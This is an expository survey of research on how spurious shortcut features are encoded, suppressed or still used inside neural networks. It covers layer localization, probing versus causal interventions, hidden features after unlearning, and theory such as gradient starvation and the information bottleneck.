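### Which part of the network causes the error

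Refitting only the final layer divides a network into two parts. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) divides four kinds of network into six blocks each, from the initial convolutional layer to the final linear classifier, and estimates how much each block contributes to the errors that a spurious feature causes.

One of the datasets has a small handwritten digit blended into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit is random in the clean version and almost always identifies the class in the skewed version. A network trained on skewed images makes more errors on clean test images than one trained on clean images. The question is which blocks cause the extra errors.

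Tsoy and Konstantinov train two networks in parallel from the same initial weights. They train the first on, for example, the clean images. At every step, they copy some of its blocks into the second network and train the second network's other blocks on the skewed versions of the same images. The trained blocks therefore adapt gradually to the copied ones, and only the data differ. Swapping blocks between two finished networks would not work, because each block has adapted to its neighbours. Refitting the blocks after a swap would also differ from the original training, in which all blocks changed together.

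To define their measures, let E(a, b) be the error on clean test images of a network whose feature extractor (every block except the final layer) trained on data a and whose final layer trained on data b. With s for skewed and c for clean,

encoding = E(s, s) − E(c, s)

forgetting = E(s, c) − E(c, c).

In the first line, both networks have a final layer trained on skewed images. Encoding is the extra error that occurs because the skewed extractor makes the spurious feature available to that layer. In the second line, both final layers were trained on clean images, so training did not favor using the spurious feature. Forgetting is the error that remains because the skewed extractor represents the core feature less well.

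A ResNet-18 initialized with ImageNet weights has the following errors. The two middle rows are approximate because they are calculated from average shares in the published results.

| Extractor trained on | Final layer trained on | Error on clean test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | Clean images | 4.3% |
| Clean images | Skewed images | 4.3% |
| Skewed images | Clean images | 9.3% |
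| Skewed images | Skewed images | 25.3% |

The skewed data add 21 points of error in total. Encoding is also 21 points (25.3 − 4.3). A final layer trained on skewed data adds no error when the extractor is clean, presumably because it can't read the digit well enough to use it. Forgetting is 5 points (9.3 − 4.3). Training the final layer on skewed images as well adds another 16 points, raising the error from 9.3% to 25.3%. Encoding and forgetting overlap, so they need not add up to the total.

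Tsoy and Konstantinov then moved the boundary between the two parts forward one block at a time and recorded how much each additional block raised each measure. The table gives the results for the same network as percentages of the total increase in error.

| Block | Encoding, digit in the corner | Forgetting, digit in the corner | Encoding, gender in CelebA | Forgetting, gender in CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
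| 1 (first layer) | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 0.9 | −3.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 26.1 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 45.6 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 19.3 | 64.5 | 15.9 |
| 6 (final layer) | 0.1 | 76.1 | 6.2 | 80.2 |

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's summary, shallow layers encode the spurious feature and deeper layers forget the core one. Encoding does come before forgetting, but it doesn't always happen in shallow layers. The digit in the corner enters mostly through the middle blocks, and almost two thirds of the effect of a person's gender, a more complex feature, enters through the fifth of six blocks.

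The word "forgetting" can also be misleading. In the networks that started from ImageNet weights, with the strongest correlations, the final layer accounts for 67% to 88% of the error described as forgetting. The final layer only weights activations that are already there, and training it on clean images removes this part of the error, so the core feature was still readable and the classifier was underusing it. Only the remaining 12% to 33%, which comes from the extractor and mostly from its last block, could reflect a weaker representation of the core feature. However, Tsoy and Konstantinov compare this remainder with a network trained on clean images, not an untrained one, so they don't show that training reduced what was readable at the start.

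Pretraining reduces this remaining error. For the digit in the corner, the ResNet-18's extractor accounted for about 5 points of error when it started from ImageNet weights and about 11 points when it started from random weights. On a version of Waterbirds, it accounted for about 5 points with pretraining and about 10 without.

No single block accounts for the failure. For the corner digit, when only one block of the ResNet-18 came from the skewed network and the other five trained on clean images, forgetting never exceeded about 5% of the total increase. The final layer caused 0.3% alone, but 76.1% when the five blocks before it had also trained on skewed images. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the fifth block alone caused more forgetting, about 24% and 21%, although the CelebA figure is imprecise. The other blocks can evidently make up for most of the damage from one bad block. In a small vision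 transformer, the single-block effects on encoding of the corner digit added up to about 150%, because protecting any one of several middle blocks weakened the path from the digit to the output.

The layers that encode a feature vary so much between datasets and architectures that there is no fixed set to protect. Tsoy and Konstantinov's measures helped predict whether freezing particular blocks or changing their learning rates would reduce the errors, but did not predict the effect of changing weight decay.

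### Erasing the easy feature during training

If a network learns a spurious feature in its early or middle blocks, and this hinders it from learning the core feature, then removing the spurious feature from those blocks should help the core feature develop. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) try this during training in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*. They attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternate between two steps.

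In the first step, the auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the activations at that layer, while the main network continues its ordinary training. No training signal flows from the auxiliary network into the main one, so the auxiliary network can use only features already present at that layer. In the second step, Tiwari and Shenoy freeze the auxiliary network and adjust the layers before it to bring its prediction as close as possible to equal probabilities for all classes. This erases the features the auxiliary network was using. The auxiliary network's size and position determine how complex the erased features can be, and Tiwari and Shenoy choose both using a validation set.

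The method doesn't require knowing which feature is spurious, but the choice of validation images can supply that information. In the controlled experiments, Tiwari and Shenoy randomised the easy feature in the validation images, which led them to select the settings that made the network use the harder one.

After training on digits whose colour and shape each identified the class perfectly, an ordinary network scored 57.0% on digits with random colours, and a network with the sieve scored 99.5%. Guessing would give 50%. The network could easily learn the shape once the sieve had suppressed the colour.

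On CelebA, probes at each layer showed that gender was easier to read than hair colour after ordinary training. As intended, the sieve made gender less readable, especially in the later layers, and hair colour became the more readable of the two. Accuracy on people who don't fit the correlation between gender and hair colour, such as blond men, rose from 52.5% to 88.0%.

The stacked digits and vehicles were much harder. In an ordinary network, probes could partly read the vehicle from the earlier layers, but less well from the later ones. Kirichenko and colleagues could not have found this decline by refitting the final layer. The sieve made the vehicle more readable in the later layers and stopped the network from using the digit. When Tiwari and Shenoy shuffled the vehicle photographs and left the digits intact, accuracy fell from 100% to 48.9%. But when they shuffled the digits, so that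 only the vehicle could help, the network with the sieve scored just 62.4%, against 58.1% for the ordinary one.

The vehicles are learnable, since GoogLeNet classified them well from the photographs alone. The poor result may be because the sieve erases any feature from which the auxiliary network can predict the label. The vehicle predicts the label as well as the digit does, so the sieve may also erase the early stages of a vehicle detector along with the digit features.

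## Interventions: readable features that are not used, and silent outputs that still hold information

Refitting the final layer shows whether a feature is still readable, but it also replaces the part of the network that determines whether the feature affects the output. To test whether a network uses a feature, experimenters keep all the weights fixed, change the activations at one layer and see whether the output changes. On Shi and colleagues' ladder of claims, claiming that a network uses a feature requires this kind of experiment.

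### Removing a feature and swapping activations

Suppose a probe with weight vector w reads slant from one layer of a digit classifier. The removal test takes each activation vector h and subtracts the part that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

The probe now gives every image the same score, and the later layers take h′ as input. If the network relied on slant to recognise digits, it should make more mistakes. If its answers stay the same, it did not need this direction at this layer, though it may still get slant from another direction.

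*Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this test to language models. As Barez and colleagues point out, the test assumes that the experimenter can remove one feature without changing anything else. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) showed why this assumption matters. They removed information about parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model, and measured how accurately it could still predict words. An older method, which repeatedly fits new probes and deletes their directions, removed 765 directions and lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 14.6%. Deleting 765 random directions lowered it further, to 4.9%, so the first drop is not evidence that BERT uses parts of speech.

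A more precise method, LEACE, needed to delete only 45 directions. Afterwards, a probe identified the part of speech with 16.3% accuracy, compared with 13.2% for always guessing the most common tag. Word accuracy fell to 71.0%, compared with 94.0% after deleting 45 random directions, so BERT does seem to use this information.

The other basic test swaps activations between two inputs. The experimenter runs the network on a source image and a target image, copies some activations from the source run into the same place in the target run, and lets the network finish. If the answer moves towards the source's answer, the copied activations influence the output. A swap can replace a whole layer, or only the coordinate along one direction v of length 1:

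h′ = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target) v.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared several methods in language models and found that all of them involve a tradeoff between changing the target feature thoroughly and leaving other features intact. Changing a feature to a different value was more reliable than removing it. For slant, this would mean giving an upright 7 the slant value of a leaning one.

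*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how swapping along a single direction can also mislead. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is +1 for one kind of image and −1 for another, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every real image, but changing it would affect later layers. Let the source be (1, 0), the target (−1, 0), and v the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The formula turns the target into (0, 1), which changes the output by activating the second unit, although no real image activates it. Copying both units from the source would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

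This also happens in real networks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that in one of Makelov and colleagues' language-model experiments, swapping activations along one direction narrowed the gap between two answers' scores by 46.7%, while swapping the whole layer's output widened the gap by 8%. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found more generally that common interventions can push activations outside their natural range, which is sometimes harmless but sometimes triggers behaviour that the network would not otherwise show.

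### A transformer that counts objects

Huang and Chang (2025) used probes and swaps on a 12-layer vision transformer in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They fine-tuned it to count between one and ten black shapes, each a square that filled one patch of the image or a rectangle that filled three. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images. At every layer, it has a list of numbers called a token for each patch, plus a class token, which it uses to make its final prediction.

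In the basic experiment, one image shows objects A and B and the other shows only A. Copying B's tokens from the first run into the second changes the network's answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying A's token from the first run into the second changes the answer from 1 to 2, even though A is in both images. The reverse swap changes it from 2 to 1. A's token must therefore carry some information about the total in the middle layers, although linear probes could read the count from object tokens only imprecisely there.

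In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those tokens no longer changes the answer. Probes also read the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but swapping that token changes the answer only in the final layers.

A token can hold an accurate count that nothing later in the network uses. As in Sanghavi's transformer, the object tokens cannot affect the answer after the last block. In the last few layers, attention could still carry information from the object tokens to the class token, but Huang and Chang suggest that it no longer does because the class token already holds the answer. In the middle layers, attention may still be adding information to the class token, and these additions would override whatever the experimenter has swapped in.

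Conversely, a token can matter even when a probe reads it badly, because attention combines many tokens. Each could hold a rough or partial count, too vague for a probe but enough to shift the total. Results from images with more objects support this. Huang and Chang took an image showing only a rectangle and copied in the rectangle's token from a version with two additional squares. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

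The probes may also have missed some of the information. Huang and Chang trained them on only 750 images, with one token of each kind per image. With 768 numbers per token, a linear probe can memorise that many examples, so its poor accuracy on new images is weak evidence that the count is faintly encoded.

A swap can have no effect even when the cue still influences the output. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) replaces the activations at a visual cue's location layer by layer, and when a swap has no effect, it concludes only that changing this location is no longer enough to undo the cue's influence. In the counting network, object B still matters after the early layers, but its influence has spread to other tokens. Huang and Chang found the same patterns in 20 pairs of images, but they tested only one trained network, and they call their account of how the count moves preliminary.

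### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

A probe's direction may combine many features, and the network need not use all of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model. The model, instructed to answer deceptively, replied "True" or "False" to each statement.

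Tiwari and colleagues divided the probe's direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a fixed set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to a small change in each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, which is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small share.

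They then removed sets of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 such features changed 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%.

| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed | Change in the probe's reading |
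| --- | --- | --- |
| The 16 features that contribute most to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 40% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| The 16 features best aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 16% |
| The 16 features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 6% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The first row shows the proposed remedy, which ranks features by their alignment with the probe multiplied by how strongly they are active. Only three of its 16 features also appear in the third row. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, hardly more than removing the first row's 16 features did.

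The result is less damaging to probes than the paper's title suggests, because a feature that points along the probe's direction but is rarely active contributes little to the probe's reading. The features that contribute most to the reading did change the answers. It is a mistake to judge which features matter by their weights alone. The gap between shared and probe-only features also narrowed, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other.

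The removed features do not control honesty. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The method also works only if the sparse autoencoder preserves what the probe reads. For a second probe in a different model, the autoencoder kept only 26% of the probe's signal, and removing autoencoder features barely affected the original probe.

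### Probes that pick unused directions

A probe can also find a direction that the network doesn't use, even when the network does use the feature. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied linear regression probes and traced this problem to fitting them without weight decay.

If the directions of variation in a layer are uncorrelated with each other, the probe's weight on each one is

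w = c / (s² + λ/n),

where c is the direction's covariance with the feature in the data, s² is its variance, λ is the strength of the weight decay and n is the number of examples. Even a direction unrelated to the feature has a small covariance by chance, typically s/√n if the feature has a standard deviation of 1. Without weight decay, its weight is then about 1/(s√n), which grows as the direction gets quieter.

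With 8,000 examples and no weight decay, the probe gives an unrelated direction a weight of about 0.01 if the direction's standard deviation is 1, and about 1.1 if it is 0.01. Setting the weight decay λ to 10,000 changes these weights to about 0.005 and 0.0001, so the low-variance direction gets the smaller weight. An activation vector can have thousands of low-variance directions, so without weight decay they can together determine the probe's direction.

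Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They used probes to read the person's birth year from the activations at the end of the name. In the swap test, they copied one person's value along the probe's direction into the run for another person and checked whether the predicted decade moved to match. For comparison, they trained one direction directly on the results of these swaps.

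| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error after a swap | Variance along the direction | Angle to the swap-trained direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe without weight decay | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Probe with the best weight decay | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The researchers would have got an error of 13.7 without swapping anything. The other two directions show that Llama uses the birth year it encodes, but someone who tested only the first probe's direction might conclude that it does not.

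Testing the probe on new examples exposes the problem in Llama, where the error of the probe without weight decay rose from 0.05 to 0.38. The same test missed it in a small transformer trained to predict sequences of symbols. There, the probe without weight decay read the network's internal estimate about ten times as accurately on held-out sequences as the best probe with weight decay, but changing the activations along the directions that probe used had virtually no effect.

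Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the strength of weight decay by the effect of interventions. Hermann and Lampinen chose it by validation accuracy, as is usual, which is sensible for their question of how readable a feature is. But a direction meant for a swap or a removal has to be tested by the effect of that intervention.

The remedy is partial, because even the best probe only halved the error after a swap in Llama. The experiments cover one large model, and the theory applies to regression, while most probes predict classes. The comparison with the swap-trained direction is also weakened because, according to *Whose Effect Is It?*, a direction trained on swaps can activate a dormant pathway even when the change it makes is no larger than the difference between two real activation vectors. But the probe with weight decay came close to that direction after fitting only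 to birth years. Swaps were used only to choose λ, so an artefact is less likely.

### An output that falls silent

In these experiments, a readable feature sometimes had no effect. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied the opposite question of whether a network still holds a feature that its output no longer shows. They used a network small enough to follow every contribution. They call the silencing of an output "suppression", but an output can be silent without the feature becoming less decodable in any layer.

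Their network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The input x has 16 numbers, one per feature. Each feature is absent in 90% of inputs, with a value of 0, and otherwise has a random strength between 0.2 and 1. An encoder E compresses these to four hidden numbers, and a decoder U with biases b rebuilds all 16:

h = Ex, x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b).

Sixteen features have to share four dimensions. In the main experiments, Samanta and colleagues gave two of the features, A and B, exactly opposite directions in the hidden layer. This makes the removal test useless for B, since deleting B's direction also deletes A's. When they tried it, the error in rebuilding A more than doubled.

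The network first learned to rebuild its inputs and was then trained to keep B's output near zero while still reporting the other 15 features. The measure of detection is AUROC, the probability that a random input with B gets a higher score than a random input without it, where 0.5 is chance.

Training with the encoder frozen brought the average AUROC of B's output to 0.505 across 100 networks. The researchers then restored only B's bias to its value from before the silencing, and the AUROC rose to 0.815. The repaired output detected 35.5% of inputs with B at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1.1% of inputs without B.

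A small example shows how changing one bias can make a silent output informative. Suppose an input with only B adds 0.3 to B's score, an input with only A subtracts 0.3, and training has lowered the bias to −1. The scores are −0.7 and −1.3, and ReLU turns both into zero. Raising the bias to −0.1 gives 0.2 and −0.4, so the output is positive for B and zero for A. Raising the bias increases all scores equally, so it can lift the higher ones above zero without changing their order.

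Making the output larger is not enough to recover the feature. Samanta and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −0.7 and −1.3 into 0.7 and 1.3. B's output was no longer silent, but it was larger for A than for B, and the AUROC was 0.159. A test that used only inputs containing B would have wrongly indicated recovery.

B necessarily survived in the hidden layer because the encoder was frozen. The experiment shows that changing one parameter may be enough to make an output at chance level work again. How well this repair works depends on the architecture. With an additional trainable layer before the output, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before the silencing. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the output shrank to about a twentieth of its size but kept an AUROC of 0.851, so it still distinguished B without the repair.

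### When the encoder can change

By contrast, in 30 networks whose encoder trained at the same rate as the decoder, B's contribution to the hidden layer shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023. The score of a linear probe for B fell from 0.867 to 0.511, and restoring the bias no longer helped. In networks that continued ordinary training with a free encoder and no pressure to silence B, the probe's score ended at 0.784, so most of the drop came with the silencing.

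A more flexible predictor, built from many small decision trees, still reached 0.722, down from 0.931. By a strict standard, then, the information was still present, but the trace was extremely faint. Random noise a tenth as large as the typical pre-silencing hidden activation lowered the tree predictor's score to 0.502, whereas with the original encoder it still scored 0.915 under the same noise.

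### How the other outputs weaken B

To test whether the penalty on B's output caused this loss, Samanta and colleagues took the 30 networks they had silenced with a frozen encoder, unfroze the encoder, and trained copies of each network on different parts of the objective.

| Training after the silencing | Length of B's contribution | Linear probe | Tree predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.200 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
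| Only the 15 other outputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| Only the 15 other outputs, with B absent from every input | 0.200 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| Only B's output | 0.176 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs nearly eliminated B, even though that objective did not include B's own output. Training only B's output, with the penalty for reporting B, left B about as readable as before.

The cause is interference. The other outputs are computed from the same four hidden numbers to which B contributes. B is independent of the other features in this data, so its contribution only adds error to their outputs. Before the silencing, keeping this contribution made B's own output more accurate. With that benefit gone, the encoder can improve the other outputs by shrinking the contribution.

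Samanta and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified case. Let v be B's contribution to the hidden layer per unit of strength, σ² the variance of B, and n the number of outputs. The error of the other outputs is

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv,

where the matrix H records how strongly those outputs respond to each hidden direction. Halving v cuts the additional error to a quarter. If everything else stays fixed, gradient descent shrinks v exponentially along every direction that the other outputs read, and leaves it alone along any direction they do not read.

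The third row of the table is a control in which B was absent from every training input, so its contribution could not change. The linear probe still fell to 0.702 because the encoder rearranged the other features around B. Only the further drop of about 0.19, to 0.508, comes from B's presence in the inputs.

### From sixteen features to an image classifier

The same pressure could act on slant in a digit classifier, but several properties of the toy network make it unusually strong there. The toy network fits 16 features into four dimensions, so B can do little to avoid interfering with the other outputs. In ResNet-50's penultimate layer, at least 1,048 directions do not affect any class score, so by the formula, interference with the scores puts no pressure on a feature along them. An autoencoder also has to reproduce the exact strength of each feature, so any disturbance adds to its error,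 while a classifier can tolerate disturbances that leave the right class's score far ahead.

It also matters whether the features are independent. In photographs, features are correlated, as water is with waterbirds. A background that helps predict the bird is partly useful, so training may preserve it. Finally, Samanta and colleagues compare B's readability with its readability when it had its own output, whereas slant never has an output in a digit classifier. They say that tests on real models remain to be done.

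Studies of machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained network forget something, offer some evidence from larger classifiers. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) applied several unlearning methods to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. After training with random labels for one class, the network never identified that class correctly, but a linear probe on the last layer's activations still identified it with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 94.0% before unlearning. The result resembles that of the autoencoder with a frozen encoder, even though all the layers here were free to change. The output for the class went silent within the first few training steps, mainly because the final classifier's weights for the class had rotated away from the class's activations. Retraining only the final classifier silenced the output just as well.

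Much of the 92.5% comes from features learned for other classes, which also help to recognise this one: a probe on a network that had never seen the class reached 77.4%. Another method, which trains the network to do worse on the unwanted class, lowered the probe's score to 67.1%, so unlearning can weaken a class's representation inside the network as well as at the output.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore classes that a vision transformer had been made to forget. They ran each image through the original network, took the features specific to the forgotten class, and inserted an amplified version into a late-middle layer of the unlearned network. For many of the 12 unlearning methods, accuracy on the class rose from near zero to over 80%. They conclude that these methods hide a class without deleting it. But the inserted features come from the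 original network, so the experiment mainly shows that the later layers can still respond to them. A network retrained without the class also "recovered" it, with up to 99.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, but the inserted features could also have supplied the answer. The only method under which the class never recovered resets whole layers, which may have destroyed both the features and the network's response to them.

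*Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) avoids this difficulty by amplifying only what a network's activations already contain. Lu and Ji studied ResNet-50s trained on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of dog photographs in which the dog's size correlates with an indoor or outdoor background. Various methods had reduced the networks' reliance on the spurious feature, but probes could still read it almost as well as after ordinary training. Lu and Ji then tripled the spurious feature's component in the penultimate layer and passed the result to the original final classifier.

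Tripling the spurious feature's component in the activations lowered worst-group accuracy on the dog photographs by 2.2 points in a network trained on balanced data and by 45.8 points in one treated with an unlearning method. Amplifying random directions had almost no effect. The spurious feature was readable in both networks, but only the final classifier of the network treated with unlearning still responded to it strongly. Last-layer retraining did not always remove this response. On CelebA, the intervention lowered worst-group accuracy by 24.5 points after last-layer retraining, compared with 2.7 points after balanced training of the whole network. Tripling a component can take activations beyond their natural range, so these figures measure how easily a spurious feature could regain its influence, not how much it influences ordinary predictions.

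## Theory: why training would weaken a feature

In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, features ended up hard to read for two reasons. Probes could read the XOR no better than chance before training, and often could not read it afterwards either, so in those cases the network had never built it. Shape could be read from randomly initialised layers, but training that paired it with colour made it less readable in some of them. Theorists can explain the first outcome fairly well, but have only partial explanations for the second.

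### Confident predictions leave little gradient

Take a task with two classes, and let m be the network's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one. The network gives the correct label a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the cross-entropy loss for that example is −log p. The slope of this loss is

d(−log p)/dm = −(1 − p).

Gradient descent therefore multiplies each example's effect on the weights by 1 − p, the same factor that slowed learning of the core feature in Qiu and colleagues' networks. This factor falls from 0.5 at a probability of 50% to 0.007 at 99.3%. It shrinks whichever feature makes the prediction confident, so once an easy feature lets the network classify most examples confidently, little gradient remains for learning a hard one.

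Suppose every training example contains an easy and a hard feature, both of which always indicate the correct label. Each feature adds a contribution z to m, and z grows at the rate s²(1 − p), where the feature's strength s is how much the score changes when the feature's weight changes by one unit. Suppose also that s is 1 for the easy feature and 0.1 for the hard one, and that training stops when m reaches 5.

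| Features in the training data | Easy feature's contribution | Hard feature's contribution | Probability from the hard feature alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 4.95 | 0.05 | 51% |
| Hard feature only, same training time | None | 0.63 | 65% |

The hard feature would have been slow to learn in any case, but competition cuts its contribution by a further factor of about 13.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation" in a study of features that differ in how often they occur. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. In the example, doubling the easy feature's strength would reduce the hard feature's contribution from 0.05 to about 0.01. The paper proves that starvation occurs between two features of unequal strength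 when they are coupled, which roughly means they share training examples.

The paper also demonstrates the effect in a network with 500 hidden units and two-dimensional inputs. When a straight line could not separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the points were shifted slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone separated the classes by a very small margin, the network did not use the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary, but penalizing large output scores did. This is good evidence for the gradient argument because, in the paper's equations, that penalty removes the coupling between the features.

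The proof assumes an extremely wide network, in which training hardly changes the features that the random initial weights provide. The proof can therefore explain why such a network ignores a feature, but not why a hidden layer fails to build one.

### An XOR label with a linear shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a network that does have to build its hard feature. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, updates the weights using small random batches of examples.) Each input has d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two bits. The third bit is a spurious feature that differs from the label in a fraction q < 1/2 of examples. The other bits are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains on new examples at every step.

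In the first phase of training, the weights are small and the scores are close to zero, so every example has a factor of about one half. Because the third bit correlates with the label, its weights start growing almost immediately. Neither XOR bit predicts the label by itself, so a weight on one grows only in proportion to the weight already on the other. Both features grow exponentially. The spurious third bit has a head start of roughly √d, but it does not yet slow the growth of the XOR feature.

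In the second phase, which takes up most of training, the network's answers follow the third bit. The network is confidently right on majority examples, so their factor shrinks towards zero. It is confidently wrong on minority examples, whose factor is close to one, but there are too few of them to make up for this, so the XOR almost stops growing.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, after about as many steps as the network would need to learn the XOR without the third bit, accuracy tends to 1 on majority examples and to 0 on minority examples as d grows.

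The theorem covers only one hidden layer and requires a nearly perfect correlation, with q far below 1/log d. The minority must therefore shrink towards nothing as the inputs get longer.

The evidence for weaker correlations is only preliminary, but it suggests that the network eventually learns the XOR. In simulations with 100 input bits, several hidden units learned it around step 500. These units had little weight on the spurious bit, while others kept their weight on it, much as Qiu and colleagues found in their experiments. LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive how long the XOR takes to overtake the spurious feature in a simplified network with one hidden unit. The table applies their formula with an initial XOR weight of 0.001, with time given as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

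| Minority share q | Spurious feature's contribution when its growth stops | Growth rate of the XOR | Time until the XOR overtakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | 571 |

In this simplified model, the XOR always wins in the end, but a stronger correlation can postpone that beyond any realistic amount of training.

The spurious feature can also shrink again. While the network relies on it alone, its contribution settles at log((1 − q)/q), where the pull from the many majority examples balances the pull from the few minority ones. Once the network learns a fully reliable core feature, it classifies both groups more confidently, which shifts this balance. The spurious contribution then drifts towards ½ log((1 − q)/q), half its earlier value. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that a weakly correlated spurious feature faded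 after the core feature emerged. However, a smaller contribution to the output does not necessarily make a feature harder for a probe to read.

Adding hidden units may not help a network find the harder feature. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer and very small initial weights. They proved that early in training, the units that matter line up along a few directions, which depend on the data, not on the number of units. On data with an XOR-like pattern, the bias towards few directions became stronger late in training. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better, and their experiments with stacked digits and photographs support this.

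### Does training compress the input?

A feature that receives no gradient stays as readable as its initial weights made it. A theory of suppression therefore has to identify what actively weakens the feature or causes other features to obscure it.

The best-known candidate is the information bottleneck theory. Let X be the input, Y the label and T the activations of one layer. According to the theory, training drives each layer towards the lowest possible value of

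I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where I is mutual information and β sets how much the label counts. In a digit classifier, keeping the slant of the writing raises the first term without raising the second, provided that slant is unrelated to the digit. An ideal layer would discard it. This would be a real loss of information, not a change of format.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that networks behave this way. Their inputs were the 4,096 possible 12-bit strings. The network had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2, and used the tanh activation function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they sorted each unit's activations into 30 equal bins. Information about the label rose during a short fitting phase, and then information about the input fell during a much longer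 compression phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall to the randomness of SGD and believed that it largely explains why deep networks avoid overfitting.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the compression with the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training in all the ReLU layers. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using a different estimator.

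A single unit shows how the measurement can make information appear to be lost. Suppose the unit computes tanh(wx) from a normally distributed input x with a standard deviation of 1. With w = 1, the activations spread over all 30 bins, and knowing an activation's bin gives about 4.9 bits of information about x. With w = 10, most activations lie close to −1 or 1, and this drops to 2.0 bits. With a very large w, nearly every activation falls in one of the two end bins, which leaves 1 bit. But x can be calculated exactly from tanh(wx) in every case, so the apparent loss comes entirely from the binning. ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights spread its positive activations over more bins.

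In a network without noise, the true mutual information between a continuous input and a layer is usually infinite, so a finite estimate depends on the bins or noise that the researcher adds. Saxe and colleagues also ruled out the randomness of SGD as the proposed cause of compression, because compression was just as strong when they removed that randomness by using the whole training set at every step. Some tanh networks overfitted while compressing, and some networks generalized well without compressing. The invertible ImageNet classifiers described earlier also suggest that good generalization doesn't require compression.

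In an experiment closer to the question of suppression, they trained a linear network on 100 inputs, 30 relevant to the task and 70 pure noise. Total information about the input did not fall, but information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell while the network was learning the relevant ones. So training can selectively reduce irrelevant information without a separate compression phase. These measurements still depend on noise added for the analysis, and information that has fallen from its peak may still be above its level in the untrained network.

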